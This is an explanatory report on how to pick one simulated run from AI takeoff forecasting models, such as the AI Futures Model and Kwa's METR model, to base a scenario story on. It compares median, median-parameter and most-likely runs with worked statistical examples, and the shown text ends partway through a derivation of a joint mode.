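# Choosing which simulated run of an AI takeoff model to turn into a story

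## What a takeoff simulation produces and why a story needs one run

An AI takeoff is the period when AI systems go from doing an AI company's programming to outperforming the best humans at nearly everything. Nobody knows exactly when it will start or whether it will last months or decades. Some researchers have built computer models that estimate the timing from guesses about what drives AI progress, such as the growth of computing power. Some of them also write scenarios, detailed stories that follow a single future month by month. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a prominent example.

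A takeoff model can produce thousands of futures, but a story has room for only one or two, so someone has to choose. Different ways of choosing give readers quite different ideas of when things happen, how fast, and which developments go together.

### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

A takeoff model is a set of equations. Given one number for each input, it produces one history, with details such as how efficient software is in 2028 and what share of research is automated by 2030. The same inputs always produce the same history.

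Nobody knows the right inputs, so the forecaster uses Monte Carlo simulation, replacing each uncertain input with a probability distribution. The computer draws one value from each distribution, solves the equations and records the dates of milestones, which are capability levels the forecaster has defined in advance. It repeats this a few thousand times. A run is one simulated future, from one draw of all the uncertain inputs. The ensemble is the full set of runs, and it represents everything the forecaster thinks could happen, as far as the equations can express it.

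METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, has a model small enough to take apart. (METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do.) The core of it is one equation for software efficiency, S, which is how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

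S′ is the speed at which S grows, L is human labour, C is computing power ("compute"), and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each one gets twice the labour when f reaches one half and ten times the labour when f reaches nine tenths. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement gets as software improves, while α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. The fraction f climbs along an S-shaped curve as C × S rises, so better software automates more of the research, which makes the software improve faster.

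Kwa's model has eight inputs, and he describes their values as educated guesses. For instance, he puts f in January 2026 between 0.25 and 0.5, and β between 0.3 and 1. One draw of all the inputs gives one curve of automation over time. Kwa plots 40 curves, and his forecast is the whole set rather than any one of them. Most reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to mid 2030s, and the median is in 2032.

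The rest of this report uses a few statistical terms. The median date for a milestone is the date by which half the runs have reached it. The mode is the date around which the most runs cluster, and it can be years away from the median. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together across the runs. Kwa draws his basic inputs independently of one another, but a modeller can also make certain inputs tend to be high together. A conditional distribution covers only the runs that meet some condition. For example, one could keep only the runs in which coding automation arrives in 2027 and look at how long takeoff lasts in those.

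The joint distribution shows which values occur together in the same run. A table that lists the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for each milestone separately omits this information, so a reader can't tell whether the runs that reach one milestone early also reach the next one early.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released a much bigger model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. By METR's count it has 33 parameters. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A model trained with twice the compute, on software twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The same formulas apply throughout, but the AI Futures Project divides the process into three stages because different factors matter most at different points.

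The first stage is the automation of coding. It ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this informally as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Formally, an AI qualifies as an AC if, when placed in the present day with no human coders and 5% of the company's compute to run on, it could keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without any AI.

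To put a date on this, the December version starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Horizons have been growing exponentially. The modellers extend the trend, guess what horizon would amount to an AC, and read off a date. They then move the date later because growth in compute and staff may slow, and earlier because AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. The horizon trend may also bend upward by itself, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

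That last correction matters a lot. According to METR's note, a single input, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. This is a good reason to run an ensemble and not to rely on time horizon alone. In August 2026 the modellers added two other ways of estimating when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster now weights the three methods by their own judgment.

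(The forecasts published alongside AI 2027 used an older and more demanding milestone, the Superhuman Coder, or SC. An SC is as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, with each of them working 30 times faster and existing in 30 copies. A date for an SC and a date for an AC are not the same forecast, and people do mix them up.)

Stage two automates research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research, leaving human researchers nothing to contribute. The length of this stage depends mainly on three inputs: how much automated coding speeds up research before compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, how good the AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly taste improves after that. In the equations, research effort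 is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments. Software efficiency then grows as it does in Kwa's model, where research effort increases growth and β slows it.

In stage three AI does all the AI research. The model tracks three milestones here:

- A Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.
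- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in practically every kind of cognitive work.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model is mainly about AI research, and its builders call the translation into general abilities very rough. A writer who wants to know when AI can run a company or a war is relying on the model's weakest part.

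How long stage three lasts depends largely on whether each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find and speeds up as taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is larger than β, improvements in taste are enough to make progress accelerate without any new compute, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. When only taste is improving, each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the December version's median estimates, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, that is about 1.2, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the runs, however, m is larger than β.

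Small differences in the inputs therefore determine whether a run goes from SAR to ASI in months or fizzles and reaches ASI only once more compute is available. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, 26% of runs got from AC to ASI in under a year and 43% in under three years.

Lifland and his colleagues treat these numbers as a starting point for their all-things-considered forecasts, which also account for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland thought the model neglected automation in chip design and manufacturing, so he raised his probability of a takeoff under three years from 43% to 60%. He moved his median for the arrival of the AC later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. His final distribution had its 10th percentile in mid-2027 and its 90th in 2085. These dates are already old, since by November 2026 Lifland,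 Halstead and colleagues all thought a SAR was likely to arrive during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The distribution's lopsided shape is still worth noticing, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th.

Forecasters sometimes edit the runs as well as the summary. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each run at a randomly chosen two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, because the model omits automated chip production. He also gave each run a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, to represent bottlenecks the equations miss. Then he reweighted all the runs to match his own view of when the AC will come. The modellers had also changed the equations so that a software improvement takes effect only after a new training run, and very fast takeoffs became rarer.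 The ensemble a writer chooses from therefore depends on whose inputs were used, which version of the model was run, and how the forecaster edited or reweighted the runs afterwards.

Two earlier models address similar questions but cover more of the economy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which starts from an estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI and simulates how quickly investment and automation would get there. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them, so his durations aren't comparable to the time from AC to ASI. For his Monte Carlo analysis, he used 10,000 runs with correlated inputs and redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy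 or 5% of research and development. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff lasted 0.8 years or less in a tenth and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the 10,000 samples as a good summary of the plausible scenarios under the model. Epoch's own *GATE* (2025) has three linked modules, in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which goes back into AI. It solves for the path of saving and investment that an ideal planner would choose, and users explore scenarios by changing the inputs. An optional extension models a different kind of uncertainty, that of investors inside the simulation, who don't know how much compute automation will take and revise their beliefs as they find out.

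### Why a story forces a choice

A chart can show uncertainty as a shaded band, but a story has to say when each event happens. The early chapters of AI 2027 have headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025", and in them a fictional company builds particular datacenters and trains a particular model with 4 × 10^27 operations. A forecast can give the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, but a story has to pick one month. Everything afterward has to fit that choice, including how many chips exist, how far behind the competitors are, and who is in government. AI 2027 acknowledges that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". It has two endings, but both follow from the same earlier chapters, so the second ending doesn't widen the range of dates at which the trouble could start.

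The dates also have to fit together. If a writer takes the arrival of coding automation from one table and the length of takeoff from another, each number might be sensible, but the two together might occur in hardly any run. The writer needs one point from the joint distribution, with a value for every variable. A run is such a point, so it makes a natural basis for a story.

A run gives the writer only an outline, though. The model doesn't include elections or treaties, and since August 2026 its builders have stated that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The writer has to add the politics. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, is a scenario written as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments step in and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

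There are five main ways to settle on a run:

- Take the median run, either by setting every input to its median or by looking for a run whose outcomes fall in the middle.
- Take the most likely run, the one where the probability peaks, which is close in spirit to setting AI 2027 in its writers' most likely year.
- Fix the date of one milestone first, and choose among the runs that hit it.
- Write the run by hand, one event after another, and use the model as a source of numbers or as a check.
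- Hand the choice to a statistical rule, such as picking the medoid, which is the actual run with the smallest total distance to all the others.

With 33 inputs it's hard to see what any of these does to the result. With two variables it's fairly easy.

### A two-variable example

The following ensemble is invented. It's no one's forecast, and the numbers are there only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each run has two quantities:

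- T is the number of years from now until coding automation.
- S is the number of years from coding automation to superintelligence, in other words the takeoff duration. (It has nothing to do with the S for software in Kwa's equation.)

Superintelligence arrives after T + S years. Both T and S are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve. T has a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. S has a median of 2 years and a log standard deviation of 1.0. The correlation between the two logarithms is 0.6.

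To make a run, draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and compute:

T = 4 × e^(0.8 z₁)

S = 2 × e^(0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂)

Here are four runs, for hand-picked values of z₁ and z₂:

| z₁ | z₂ | T (years) | S (years) | T + S (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
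| 1.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 20.6 |

A real simulation would go on to several thousand rows.

A lognormal distribution suits waiting times because they can't be negative and people tend to misjudge them by a factor, not by a fixed number of years. The median of T in this ensemble is 4 years, and T is as likely to be more than 8 years as less than 2. The distribution is therefore right-skewed, with long waits spread farther from the median than short ones. Lifland's forecast, with its 90th percentile in 2085, is skewed the same way. About two thirds of the runs have T between 1.8 and 8.9 years, and about two thirds, not necessarily the same runs, have S between 0.7 and 5.4 years. S is more uncertain than T relative to its size.

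The correlation comes from z₁, which appears in both formulas. A low z₁ brings coding automation forward and also tends to shorten the takeoff that follows. One can think of z₁ as the general difficulty of AI progress. If progress is easy, it's probably easy both before and after coding automation. The AI Futures Model has a link in the same direction. The correlation is only 0.6, with plenty of exceptions, because z₂ affects S alone. For example, takeoff lasts more than three years in the second row of the table despite early coding automation, and little more than one year in the third row despite late coding automation.

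## Choosing the median run

Choosing the median run requires first deciding which numbers to put in order, because a median is defined for a list of numbers and a run is a whole history. There are at least four ways to do this, and people use the word "median" for all of them. The median run seems like a safe choice because half of the simulated futures go faster and half go slower, so a story set in the middle shouldn't be too far from most of them.

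### Four different medians

- The median-parameter run comes from setting every input to its median and solving the equations once. It needs no simulation.
- The median-date run is an actual member of the ensemble. The forecaster sorts all the runs by the date of one milestone and takes the run in the middle of the list.
- The pointwise median is a curve. For each date, the forecaster sorts the runs by their values on that date and keeps the middle value, then joins up the values for all the dates.
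- The phase-median timetable uses the median length of each phase, with the phases laid end to end.

Several newspapers mistakenly compared an old most-likely year with a new median-parameter date. The AI Futures Project then published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which has a table with separate columns for a milestone's median arrival date and its arrival date with median parameters, and which warns that the two sometimes differ significantly.

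In the two-variable example, T is the number of years until coding automation and S is the takeoff duration. The four methods give these results:

| Method | Coding automation | Takeoff duration | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median-parameter run | year 4 | 2 years | year 6 |
| Phase-median timetable | year 4 | 2 years | year 6 |
| Pointwise median | year 4 | 2.4 years | year 6.4 |
| Median-date run, sorted by superintelligence date | varies | varies | year 6.4 |

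The median-parameter run sets both random numbers, z₁ and z₂, to zero, so T is 4 and S is 2. It matches the phase-median timetable only because the formulas are simple. Real takeoff models have feedback loops and thresholds, so the two usually differ.

Suppose each run is at stage 0 before coding automation, stage 1 during takeoff and stage 2 after superintelligence. The pointwise median stage rises to 1 in year 4, when half the runs have automated coding, and to 2 around year 6.4, when half have reached superintelligence. This curve shows a takeoff of 2.4 years, although the median takeoff in the ensemble is 2 years.

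### Medians do not add

Only about 46% of the runs have reached superintelligence by year 6. A writer with a table of phase lengths would naturally arrive at year 6 by adding the four years until coding automation to the two years of takeoff.

The mean of T + S is the sum of the two means, about 5.5 + 3.3 = 8.8 years, whatever the correlation between T and S. Medians don't generally add this way, because a median depends only on how many runs lie on each side of it. For example, if three runs have phases of 3 + 8, 4 + 1 and 9 + 2 years, the median first phase is 4 years and the median second phase is 2. A long delay in either phase is enough to make the total long, so the totals are 11, 5 and 11 years, and their median is 11 rather than 6.

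The size of the error depends on the correlation between the phases. In the two-variable example, the median for superintelligence would be year 6, the exact sum of the two medians, if T and S always rose and fell together, and about year 7 if they were independent. With the correlation of 0.6, it is year 6.4. Readers can't correct the sum from a table that lists only the median of each phase, because the table omits the correlation.

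The same thing happens in published forecasts, and the difference can be much larger. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, gives 2038.3 as the median date when AI could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and 2043.3 for 100%. These dates are five years apart, but the median time between the two milestones is 2.9 years, so a writer who took the story's dates from the two medians would show a takeoff about 1.7 times as long as the typical one. For tasks in software and hardware research, the median dates are 6.2 years apart, but the median time between the milestones is 4.3 years.

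The 2.9-year median covers only the 89% of runs that reach full automation by 2100. If all the excluded runs had extremely long takeoffs, the median would rise to about three and a half years, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. That is still well short of five, so most of the discrepancy comes from subtracting medians.

Lifland's forecasts from around the start of 2026 look contradictory for this reason. His median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. Kwa's *Summary of the AI Futures Model* gives Lifland's median time from there to superintelligence as two years, which would seem to put superintelligence in mid-2034. Yet the AI Futures Project records his median for TED-AI, the weaker milestone of matching top human experts, as January 2035. The weaker AI doesn't have to arrive later in any single run. His distribution for the Automated Coder had a very long right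 tail, and medians from distributions like that needn't form a consistent timeline. A writer who copied all three numbers into one story would have superintelligence arriving before expert-level AI.

### One end date, very different speeds

Choosing the median-date run avoids this problem, because every date in it comes from the same simulated history. The drawback is that runs with the same end date can differ greatly in what happens before it. In the two-variable example, a run with T = 2 and S = 4.4 reaches superintelligence at year 6.4, and so does a run with T = 5.5 and S = 0.9. Either could be the median run.

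The two runs would make very different stories. In the first, AI replaces human programmers two years from now, and governments and companies then have more than four years to react before superintelligence. In the second, human programmers are still needed for five and a half years, and superintelligence follows eleven months later. A chapter about negotiating a treaty during takeoff would be more plausible in the first story, because the negotiators would have years instead of months.

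These two runs are toward the edges, but even the middle 80% of runs that end around year 6.4 have takeoffs lasting from 0.9 to 3.7 years. Chance determines which of these runs has the median end date. If the forecaster repeats the simulation with fresh random draws, the median date will barely move, but the run with that date may have a very different takeoff.

The median run also depends on the milestone chosen. Sorting by the date of coding automation puts a run with T = 4 in the middle, and the middle 80% of such runs have takeoffs between 0.7 and 5.6 years. Sorting by takeoff duration fixes S at 2 but lets the arrival date vary. Kwa sorts by duration when he reports that the 50th-percentile sample in the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's inputs, takes five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. That figure doesn't show whether the five years begin in 2028 or 2045.

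A sensible writer would search near the middle of the list for a run whose takeoff is also ordinary, such as the one with T = 4.3 and S = 2.1 in the two-variable example. But this adds a second criterion, and a model with many outputs allows many more. A run can have a typical end date and a typical takeoff but a very unusual amount of compute. Statistical methods such as band depth rank whole curves by how central they are, so the ranking doesn't depend on one hand-picked date.

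### Combining curves can change their shape

Forecasters often draw a summary curve through the ensemble, and a writer might use that curve as the story's plot. Suppose there are only three runs. In each, AI capability starts at 0 and jumps to 1 overnight, at year 2 in the first run, year 4 in the second and year 12 in the third.

The mean of the three runs is 0 until year 2, one third until year 4, two thirds until year 12, and 1 from then on. With thousands of runs, the steps would be too small to see, and the mean would look like a gradual rise over many years. A story based on the mean would therefore describe a slow takeoff, even though takeoff is instant in every run.

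The pointwise median does better here because it keeps the jump abrupt and gives it a sensible date. It stays at 0 until year 4, when the second of the three runs jumps, and then jumps to 1. It would do the same if the slowest run jumped at year 40 instead of year 12.

In that example the pointwise median happens to match a real run, because the runs never cross. The fastest run is never behind the other two, and the slowest is never ahead of them. Runs in a takeoff model do cross, since an early start can lead to a plateau and a late start can lead to a rush. The following capability levels are invented:

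| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Run B | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Run C | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Pointwise median | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The median comes from run C in year 2, run A in year 4 and run B in year 6, and no single run goes from 2 to 4 to 9. A writer who needs to explain why progress sped up after year 4 won't find a cause in the model, because the median curve switches from run A to run B.

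With several variables, the median curves may not fit the model's equations. Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency in every run, but the median of a product generally isn't the product of the medians. A story that took its chips, algorithms and AI capability from separate median curves would contain three numbers that don't multiply correctly. A related problem occurs in epidemiology, where pointwise summaries of simulated epidemic curves can understate the height of the peaks.

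Kwa avoids summary curves in his main charts, and the 40 runs he plots in his note for METR differ in ways that a median curve would hide. When automation is fast, the number of human and AI coders grows so quickly that each has much less compute than today. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, compute per coder stays about level. A writer describing work at an AI company during takeoff would need to know which kind of run the story follows.

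### Setting every input to its median

The median-parameter run has none of these stitching problems because it follows the model's equations throughout, so earlier events cause later ones. However, median inputs may not produce median outcomes.

In Davidson's model, takeoff lasts about five years when each input is set to his best guess, but the median in his Monte Carlo simulation is about three years. A best guess isn't necessarily a median, but it works the same way here because it gives each input one central value.

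He traces the difference to two causes. One of his main inputs is the effective FLOP gap, the factor by which effective compute must grow between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform them all. His best guess is 10,000, but a gap that large isn't possible in every run. If full automation needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, a gap of 10,000 would mean AI could already do 20% of the tasks. Ruling out such combinations lowers the median gap in the simulation to about 2,000, which shortens the median takeoff from five years to four. The other cause is that the simulation allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the median takeoff by another year.

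The five-year takeoff comes from a single run with one value per input, and the three-year takeoff is the median of the Monte Carlo runs, so neither is a mistake. Epoch AI's website has both a "playground", where visitors enter the inputs and see a single run, and the Monte Carlo results. Someone who visits only the playground could easily conclude that takeoff lasts two years longer than the median.

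The median-parameter run is also odd because every uncertain input turns out exactly as expected, whereas almost every other run has several inputs that would have surprised the forecaster. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs by METR's count. If they were all independent, the chance of every input falling in the middle half of its distribution would be one in 2³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. Some are correlated, so the true chance is somewhat higher. Even if each input only had to avoid the top and bottom tenth of its distribution, just one run in about 1,600 would qualify.

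The difference between the median-parameter run and a typical run matters more for a story than for a forecast. In a typical run, something goes unexpectedly well and something else unexpectedly badly. For example, coding automation might come easily while research taste stalls. The median-parameter run is smoother because the forecaster set every parameter to its median.

### The threshold problem

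Smoothness can be harmful because small changes in the inputs to the AI Futures Model can cause large changes in the run. When only research taste is improving, each doubling takes b = 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Successive doublings therefore get shorter if b is below 1 and longer if it is above 1.

With Lifland's median inputs, b is about 1.2, but 38% of the runs have b below 1. The AI Futures Project found that b is below 0.7 in 17% of the runs, which makes them at least as aggressive as the takeoff model behind AI 2027 with that model's own median inputs. A reader who sees only the median-parameter run won't see a taste-only singularity, which occurs in more than a third of the runs.

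A bit of arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and b stays constant:

| b | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |

The last five doublings take less than three months in total at b = 0.7 and more than nine years at b = 1.2. These figures show how different the two regimes are, and an intermediate value of b doesn't produce a mixture of them. The figures aren't outputs of the AI Futures Model, in which compute keeps growing, coding automation still helps a little, and intelligence eventually approaches a limit.

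Many runs with b above 1 still reach superintelligence quickly because compute is growing, so b = 1 is not the border between fast and slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project also finds that takeoff from the Superhuman Coder to superintelligence is as fast as the old model's median in 38% of the runs. This is the same percentage as before but a different set of runs, because it is based on takeoff duration rather than b. The median-parameter run leaves out the self-accelerating process but loses only some of the speed.

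The old takeoff model was worse in this respect. It assumed no growth in compute, so a run without accelerating doublings could take a very long time, and the model's outcomes were more "binary", as the modellers put it. When runs split into a fast group and a slow group, the median may fall between them, where there are very few runs. Adding compute growth produced more runs in the middle.

The median falls on whichever side of a threshold has more of the runs, however small the majority. If the share of runs with b below 1 rose from 49% to 51%, the median of b would move from above 1 to below it. A story based on the median would then change from slowing doublings to an intelligence explosion, even though the forecaster's beliefs had hardly changed.

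The forecasters seem to be on opposite sides of this line. Two of the inputs that determine b are the taste slope, which is how fast AI research taste improves with effective compute, and the ratio of a top researcher's taste to a median researcher's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland raised his median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his median for the ratio from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's medians were already 3 and 4.

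A taste-only singularity requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find (m above β), and the December medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. m is proportional to both the slope and the logarithm of the researcher ratio. If 0.248 came from Lifland's earlier pair of values, his updated values give an m of about 0.29, still below β, while Kokotajlo's give about 0.38, above it. This rough calculation uses the same β for both men, but it suggests that whether the "median-parameter run" has an accelerating takeoff could depend on whose medians the writer uses.

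### One input that moves the date by two decades

The threshold affects what happens after coding automation. The date of coding automation is sensitive to a different input, the time-horizon setting, which can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The median-parameter run gives a single date and doesn't show how much it depends on a guess about that setting.

Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this input well, so his eight-input model doesn't use it. He starts instead from the rate at which software efficiency is improving, which he assumes is fivefold a year in January 2026. Having fewer inputs also makes the median-parameter run less unusual. With eight independent inputs, about one run in 256 has all of them in the middle half of their distributions, so an ensemble of a few thousand would include about a dozen such runs.

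Kwa's sensitivity analysis is a useful compromise between a single run and the whole ensemble. He fixes one input at a chosen value, draws all the others at random, and records the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research, then repeats this with the fixed input at other values. This shows the effect of each input given the uncertainty in all the others. A more common method holds the other inputs at their medians, which shows only what happens close to the median-parameter run.

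The median date depends most on two inputs. The first is β, and even at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is only 2034. The second is how much software has to improve to produce more automation. For the median to pass 2036, raising automation from 50% to 73% would have to take about a 37-fold improvement in software efficiency. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 would need high values of both inputs. The median of about 2032 is therefore fairly robust within the model, and a writer could use it without worrying that it rests on a single guess.

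Some of that sturdiness comes from Kwa's deliberately conservative choices. His model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and it never lets AI automate quite 100% of the research. These choices also remove the threshold, so the model has no taste-only singularity that the median run could miss. Someone writing a takeoff story needs the part he removed, and Kwa himself regards the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of the takeoff that follows.

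### The case for the median-parameter run

Despite these problems, the AI Futures Project used the median run when it compared its December 2025 model with the older AI 2027 model. Its stated reason was "ease of reasoning", which is a better reason than it may sound.

The new model with median inputs puts the Superhuman Coder in December 2031. One version of the old model, also with median inputs, had it in January 2027. Because each model gives a single history, the modellers could change one thing at a time and see how far the date moved. They attributed the five years roughly as follows:

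| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly about time horizon | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a mistake. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and the modellers hadn't noticed. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the Superhuman Coder. Both errors would have been harder to track down by comparing two sets of several thousand runs, where every percentile moves by a different amount.

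The shortcut made little difference for this purpose, since the medians of the two full distributions were also five years apart. But the December 2031 date alone doesn't show that the new model still gave a 9% chance of the Superhuman Coder arriving before the old model's median.

A fixed baseline also helps answer "what if" questions. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating time-horizon trend with a plain exponential one and kept his other inputs fixed, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date came back to 2030. But he wasn't sure the other inputs should have stayed fixed. If the trend is exponential, a given time horizon means something different, so the horizon required for an Automated Coder should probably change too. Such connections between inputs are easy to overlook when setting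 them one by one.

The median-parameter run is also easier to trust, because the writer doesn't choose it from a set of runs and anyone with the published medians and the code can reproduce it exactly. A sampled run depends on random draws, so readers have to trust that the writer didn't pick it for its drama. Among 10,000 runs there is probably one to suit almost any argument, such as a slow takeoff in the 2040s to reassure people or a three-month one to alarm them.

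A writer who chooses the median run still has to choose a model version and whose medians to use. The AI Futures Model's website displayed Lifland's by default until January 2026, when the project switched to Kokotajlo's because journalists kept treating Lifland's dates as Kokotajlo's. The writer can also pick whichever of the four medians is most convenient and call it "the median". Choosing the median therefore protects against cherry-picking only if the writer states which median it is and whose inputs went into it.

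Medians also make revisions easy to follow without looking at a distribution. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

A story based on the median run can still be wrong if the future turns out to be unusual. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's data that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, so a story based on any of the group's medians would have missed it.

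The choice between medians matters less when the milestone is close. In the same November post, Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the recent growth of AI research taste to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. They get July or September 2027, depending on whether they account for uncertainty in the inputs, a difference of two months.

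## Choosing the most likely run

A story about the median run can still seem evasive to a reader who wants to know what will probably happen. The writer can't tell the most likely run instead, because a simulation doesn't have one. Each run is a random draw, no two are alike, and all count equally. "Most likely" has a meaning only after the writer has decided which features of the future to compare.

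People use the phrase for three different things:

- The modal date is the most likely date or year for one milestone, taken alone.
- The joint mode is the combination of values of several variables at which their joint probability density is highest.
- The step-by-step path starts from today, takes the likeliest next event, then the likeliest event after that, and continues to the end of the story.

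When waiting times are right-skewed, as they are in AI forecasts, each of these usually gives a faster story than the median. The joint mode can be absurdly fast.

### The most likely date

In the two-variable example, T, the number of years until coding automation, has a median of 4, but its density peaks at 2.1. Density is probability per unit of time, so the runs are packed most tightly at the peak. The peak of a lognormal variable is its median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is the log standard deviation, so the peak falls further below the median as the forecaster's uncertainty grows. For T, the peak is 4 × e^(−0.64) = 2.1 years. For S, the takeoff duration, it is 2 × e^(−1) = 0.74 years, or about nine months.

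Forecasters normally report a modal year, because the chance of an event at one exact moment is zero. The chances for T by whole years are:

| Coding automation arrives in | Probability |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4% |
| Year 2 | 15% |
| Year 3 | 17% |
| Year 4 | 14% |
| Year 5 | 11% |
| Year 6 | 8% |
| Later | 31% |

Year 3 is the most likely year for coding automation, with a probability of about 17%. There is a 64% chance that it comes later and a 19% chance that it comes earlier. Someone who plans for year 3 will probably be early, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

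The peak is also quite flat. In a simulation with 1,000 runs, luck alone would put the second year ahead of the third about one time in five. So the modal year can jump when the forecaster's beliefs have hardly changed.

The modal year can also stay the same when the forecaster's views have changed a lot. Suppose the forecaster decides there's a one-in-five chance that coding automation never happens, and scales down the other probabilities accordingly. The median rises from 4 years to 5.2, but the modal year is still the third, now with a 13% chance. The mode gives almost no information about long delays, which are much of what AI forecasters disagree about.

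Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape because, as the AI Futures Project has explained, growth in compute and human labour slows in later years. If AI hasn't automated coding before that slowdown, each remaining bit of progress takes longer, so the late runs spread out over more years.

### The most likely combination

A story needs values for several variables at once, so the writer might look for the joint mode. In the two-variable example, the writer can find it with a little calculus.

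Let x be the pair (ln T, ln S) and μ the pair (ln 4, ln 2). The matrix Σ holds the variances of the two logarithms and their covariance:

| Σ | ln T | ln S |
|---|---|---|
| ln T | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ln S | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The variances are 0.8² and 1.0², and the covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.0. With T and S measured in years, the logarithm of their joint density is, apart from a constant,

−(x₁ + x₂) − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

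The second term is the ordinary bell curve, which is highest at the medians. The first term comes from converting logarithms back into years. Halving a wait and doubling it are equal steps on a log scale, but halving covers fewer years, so the same number of runs falls within a shorter span. This shifts the peak toward shorter waits.

At the peak the slope is zero in both directions, so Σ⁻¹(x − μ) = −**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Rearranging gives x = μ − Σ**1**, and the joint mode is exp(μ − Σ**1**). Multiplying Σ by a column of ones just adds up its rows, which come to 1.12 and 1.48:

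T = 4 × e^(−1.12) = 1.3 years

S = 2 × e^(−1.48) = 0.46 years

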